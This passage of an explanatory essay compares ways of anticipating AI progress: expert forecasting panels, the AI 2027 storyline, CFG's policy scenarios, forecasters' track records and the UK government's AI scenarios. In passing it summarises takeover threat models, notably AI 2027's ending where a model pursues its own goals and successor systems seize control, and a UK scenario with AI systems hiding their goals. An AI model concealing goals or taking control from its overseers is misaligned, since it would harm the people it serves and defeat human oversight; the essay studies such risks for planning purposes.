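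The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, collects dated, numerical forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began with about 340 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. The institute also asks the questions of forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

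A median cancels out some individual errors but not those that most of the panel shares. If nearly all the experts overlook the same bottleneck, adding more of them won't help. Forecasts also can't be scored until their questions resolve. Skill at forecasting benchmark results six months ahead is little evidence that someone can forecast whether AI will threaten human survival by 2040, and that forecast is needed before it can be scored. Forecasters partly get round this by breaking a distant question into nearer ones, but somebody still has to judge how the near events bear on the distant one.

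A forecasting panel rewards only accuracy, whereas a Delphi panel exists mainly to bring out and share experts' arguments. Forecasters don't need to explain how an event would come about or what to do about it. People concerned with AI safety have tried to address both questions with scenarios.

### One dated storyline: *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others through the AI Futures Project, the non-profit he leads. The scenario tells one story in dated steps. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems overtake human programmers and then human researchers. The staff find signs that the newest model is pursuing its own goals, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue.

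The story splits at that decision. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and its successor systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. It then builds superintelligence that obeys its overseers, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed to predict accurately and were not recommending either path.

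The team worked forward from the present, asking at each stage what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The team later added a second ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

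Quantitative models supply many of the dates and numbers. One uses chip production, hardware efficiency and supply limits to project that the leading company's computing power will grow about 3.4 times a year. Another estimates when AI will match the best human programmers, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called that measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A third model estimates how many times faster AI makes AI research, so a multiplier of three means that a company makes three years' progress in one year.

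The team took seriously the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less. Ten doublings, from one working week to about 20 working years, would then take 23 months instead of 36. The doubling times also add up to a finite total, 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, when the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real system could have one, so the formula must fail before then. Still, it shows how a modest assumption about acceleration can move the forecast date for very capable AI years earlier.

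Such a detailed story is very unlikely to come true in full. If it needed ten independent steps and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the main events, but the team's median estimates were later. A reader who took the title as the team's central forecast would expect superintelligence sooner than the team did.

Still, a storyline can reveal things that a list of probabilities can't. To write the committee scene, the team had to decide who would know about the warning signs, who could stop the project and what the Chinese rival would be doing that month. A figure such as "30% chance of serious misalignment" doesn't prompt a planner to notice that nobody outside the company has the authority to intervene.

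The dates also let critics find errors early. In the LessWrong thread where tdo posted GPT-5's results in August 2025, one reader pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of the month, while the best model stood at 75%. The claims about AI's goals are harder to test, because a benchmark score below the projected line is some evidence about the pace of progress but very little about whether a superintelligent system would turn on its makers.

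### Ten endings without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that works on policy for new technologies. CFG's *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, sets out five scenarios to help policymakers test policies against a range of futures. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. They are organised by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones lead development.

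CFG argues that advanced AI strains ordinary foresight tools. AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. If this loop starts a few months earlier, AI could be far more capable two years later. Historical comparisons offer little guidance, because few earlier technologies improved themselves. Important decisions may also come too quickly for a long-range planning exercise. During its own project, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025, the centre had to revise its drafts as new Chinese models appeared. It concluded that even one or two months can substantially change the expected path.

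The loop is also awkward for the 2 x 2 method, because a driver that influences almost everything else makes a poor independent axis. CFG responded with morphological analysis, which lists the key parameters of a problem and combines their possible values:

1. The team identified 25 parameters that could change major decisions and cut them to nine, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. They include automated AI research, guardrails against misuse and a binding international safety agreement.
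2. Each parameter either happens or doesn't. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as happening if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
3. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, checking parameters in pairs and threes. It ruled out an escalating AI race between the US and China without automated research, for example, which removes a quarter of the 512 at once.
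4. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote each one year by year.

Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts, in a process that borrowed from Delphi. The Arms Race scenario originally ended in open conflict, but after the experts' feedback the team added a second ending in which the rivalry settles into a long stand-off.

The method makes its assumptions visible enough to question. CFG ruled out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. But it counts the lead as narrow whenever the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, which includes cases where a Chinese developer is far in front. The exclusion therefore assumes that the front-runner isn't Chinese. The team also left out futures where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download,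 cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more for policy and not because harmless futures are unlikely. The share of the ten endings that go badly is therefore not an estimate of the danger.

CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think through each future instead of asking which is most probable. Like the Copenhagen institute, it still makes some broad predictions. It tells policymakers that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a probability judgement about all ten endings together.

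It also uses forecasters' numbers. Its Take-off scenario bases the top speed of progress in 2025 on the median prediction for a METR test of AI research skills on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For most years, the computing projections from *AI 2027* serve as an upper limit on the size of training runs. Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, were also among the 20 experts. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

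### The three approaches compared

The table compares the Copenhagen institute's approach with numerical forecasting and the AI safety scenario. The two projects in the last column differ most in their use of probability.

| | Copenhagen institute | Numerical forecasting | AI safety scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which choices hold up in several futures? | What will happen, by when and how probably? | How could advanced AI cause severe harm, and what could prevent it? |
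| Time span | Often a decade or more | Until the question resolves, from months to decades | *AI 2027*: 2025 to about 2030. CFG: 2025 to between 2028 and 2032 |
| Output | Several stories and a set of tested options | A probability or range that people can score | *AI 2027*: one dated storyline with two endings. CFG: five scenarios with ten endings |
| Use of probability | None for scenarios | Central | *AI 2027*: in the models behind the story. CFG: none for scenarios |
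| Intended user | Companies, public bodies and civic organisations | People comparing options, such as officials and funders | *AI 2027*: AI researchers, officials and the public. CFG: policymakers |

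## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

Forecasters' mixed record on AI makes the institute's refusal to predict it easier to defend. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities.

### Can anyone forecast AI well enough to act on it?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that did occur:

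| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a forecaster gives many events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them should happen. These four results aren't independent, though, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain most of the table. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about all technology. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilo in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts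 more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that simply extended the current trend. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a formula. Forecasters' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a planner can't use the results to decide whose view of an AI catastrophe to trust.

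Forecasts made one year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
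| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The largest proportional errors concerned money and public opinion. That fits the institute's argument that AI's effects depend on how the rest of society responds.

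Forecasters were too cautious again in 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was lower than predicted. The project was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58–66%, but the median across individual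 predictions was 84%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, because the August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including a coding score that the scenario had set too high. The team also called its mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss", since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

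Meanwhile, Kokotajlo and Lifland kept changing their own forecasts. The table shows the dates by which they gave a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
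|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 they moved much further. METR had studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that a combined test score for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. By a rough calculation, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without that contribution (1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7).

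Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They estimated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

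The revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.08. METR also removed from the public report its evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change.

A hospital board could reasonably have used these forecasts to assume that software would improve quickly, but not to choose the year, because Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months. Forecasters can reply that everyone at least saw the revisions and the reasons for them.

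More of the 2022 tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030, when further questions resolve. The forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027 can be checked sooner, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The forecasters are also urging companies to pause, and if companies do, the forecast can't be scored.

### Do scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

The best-known evidence against scenarios comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of several political outcomes, then had them work through detailed stories of how each might happen. Afterwards they rated many of the outcomes as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because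 they could easily imagine each story.

This could change the invented hospital's decision. Its advisers gave "Delegated care" a 42% chance and the other three futures 58% between them. Suppose a vivid workshop raises these estimates to 50% and 90%, a total of 140%. Scaling them back to 100% leaves "Delegated care" at 36%. The AI contract is worth signing only if that future has more than a 40% chance, so the board would now reject it, although nobody has learned anything new about software or the law.

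Practitioners can answer that scenarios are not probability estimates. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies writes in its toolkit that scenarios are meant to challenge assumptions, not to be right or wrong. But a board that has read four scenarios still has to decide whether to sign, and a memorable scenario can seem more likely even when no probabilities are given. Wind-tunnelling adds a further problem, because it counts an option as robust if it does well in most scenarios. If the team writes three scenarios about weak software and one about strong software, the training programme and the contract will score differently than if it had written two of each.

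A better defence of scenarios is that people often start with probabilities that are too low. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% to an Olympiad gold would have been more accurate if a good scenario had raised their estimate to 10%. Whether a scenario distorts a reader's judgement therefore depends partly on the reader's existing error, which nobody knows in advance.

For *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf ran a controlled experiment in which management students made a strategic decision using either scenario planning or other planning methods. Scenario planning weakened the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether someone describes the same facts as a gain or a loss. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, because a person can become less sensitive to wording and still overrate a vivid story. The students worked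 on a written case, so the experiment can't show how executives' decisions turn out years later.

In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well companies' foresight matched their needs and compared this with the companies' results several years later. Firms with well-matched foresight were more profitable and grew more in market value. Measuring foresight first makes it less likely that good results caused the foresight, but good management could still have caused both.

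A researcher can find that firms practising foresight earn more than other firms even if foresight has no effect on returns. Suppose half of all firms are well managed and earn a 12% return, while the rest earn 6%. If 60% of the well-managed firms practise foresight and only 20% of the others do, firms with foresight will earn 10.5% on average and firms without it 8%.

A convincing test would randomly assign teams facing the same real decision to use scenarios, forecasts or both, and later compare the results. It would need many teams and several years, which helps explain why the field relies on student experiments and company surveys.

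### How extreme may a scenario be?

The toolkit's warning about extreme scenarios concerns how far to push a particular audience. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies tells practitioners to find the edge of people's comfort zone and push them "just past that", and it accepts that what provokes one group can be routine for another. It has a separate category, wild cards, for events that seem improbable but would have a large impact.

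People concerned with AI safety object that the least comfortable futures may matter most. If one future has a 4% chance of costing a country 1,000 billion kroner and another has a 40% chance of costing 50 billion, the expected losses are 40 billion and 20 billion. A workshop that drops the unlikely future to keep its audience leaves out the larger expected loss. The argument's weakness is that anyone can make a story seem important by raising the stakes, so the story also needs a believable mechanism and at least a rough probability.

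Mathematics is a good test of how well people judge what is extreme. In August and September 2025, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, ran a survey of 277 experts that covered the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 6% in the first year.

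OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof-checking programs. In early 2025, most readers would have thought it careless to write a scenario that put both results in 2026. Yet the experts' 60% will look fairly good under the usual scoring rule, because the question asked only about 2040 and did not measure how far off the timing was.

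The speed-up at Anthropic is a second case. If METR's estimate is right, AI is now accelerating AI research more than it does in a scenario that many readers considered alarmist.

These cases support the safety authors' point that a future that sounds implausible may be quite likely. But somebody picked these cases because they happened. The Chinese merger in *AI 2027* and the bet that AI would make 99% of the internet's content also sounded dramatic. A fair test would need a list of extreme claims that people wrote down beforehand, including all the ones that failed.

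The cases don't refute the institute's warning either, because it concerns how people react to a scenario, not whether the scenario comes true. Even a correct scenario doesn't help a board that stops reading it, and one remedy is to show every step leading to the extreme outcome. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that the team valued detail because it produces specific hypotheses. Tetlock's experiments suggest a risk in this approach, because the detail that keeps sceptical readers interested can also make them overconfident.

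Researchers could test the institute's warning cheaply by randomly giving managers a mild, moderate or extreme version of the same scenario and recording their expectations and choices before and after.

### Can the approaches be combined?

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners first write scenarios that differ in important ways. For each one, they identify early events that would suggest the world is heading that way, and turn these into questions about whether the events will happen by a given date. Forecasters give probabilities and update them as news arrives, which shows which scenario is becoming more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend clusters of questions because a single event is rarely enough to tell which scenario is unfolding.

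The hospital could ask whether a parliamentary committee will back a supplier-liability bill by June 2027. Suppose the planners think this has a 60% chance if the law is heading towards supplier liability and a 10% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, then gives these rounded figures:

| Future | Before | If the committee backs the bill | If it doesn't |
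|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated care | 42% | 68% | 27% |
| The signature queue | 18% | 5% | 26% |
| Licensed too early | 12% | 19% | 8% |
| Pen and paper | 28% | 8% | 40% |

The contract is worth signing if the chance of "Delegated care" is above 40%, so the committee's vote on the bill could decide whether the board should sign. The board has a good reason to wait for the vote if the supplier will hold the price. Before then, it can ask a forecasting panel how likely the committee is to back the bill. The planners' figures imply a 37% chance. If the panel estimates 60% instead, the chance of "Delegated care" rises to about 52%.

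The British government has followed this approach only in part. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced five scenarios that the office had developed in 2023. For the 2023 scenarios, more than 70 experts helped to identify five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

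The 2026 edition keeps the method but rewrites the evidence and the stories. It separates job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what it does to employment are different questions. That makes six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | AI capability in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption and little economic gain |
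| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Cheap open models spread, and so does misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | New jobs, shared safety standards and an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Many people lose their jobs, and profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

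The office added the new theme, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. Take-Off puts the central fear of AI safety authors into an official planning document, alongside milder futures that a cautious department can start with.

The office put the scenarios' likelihoods outside the project's scope, but some of its findings imply them. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the office presumably considers it less likely than some of the others. A department that gives all five scenarios equal weight would be ignoring the office's view.

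The office says that the scenarios can help provide early warnings. Each one has a summary, a chart of its six scores, a narrative and an outlook to 2040, but none has a separate section for indicators. The narratives contain events that could serve as indicators. In Slow Burn, for example, a market correction hits AI companies in 2028 and progress slows after that year. Departments could turn these events into forecasting questions with little effort.

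They couldn't simply divide 100% among the five stories, however, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, and many other combinations are possible. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it admits that law or culture could prevent this. As a result, none of the five stories closely matches the hospital's "signature queue", where excellent software waits for a human signature. It would be easier to assign probabilities to the three levels of capability, because AI in 2030 should roughly fit one of them.

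Regular questions would also show when a scenario needs rewriting. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score, at which AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. Five months after the scenarios were published, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A human mathematician took part, so the description may still hold, but the scenarios meant to be cautious about AI now require progress to stall very soon.
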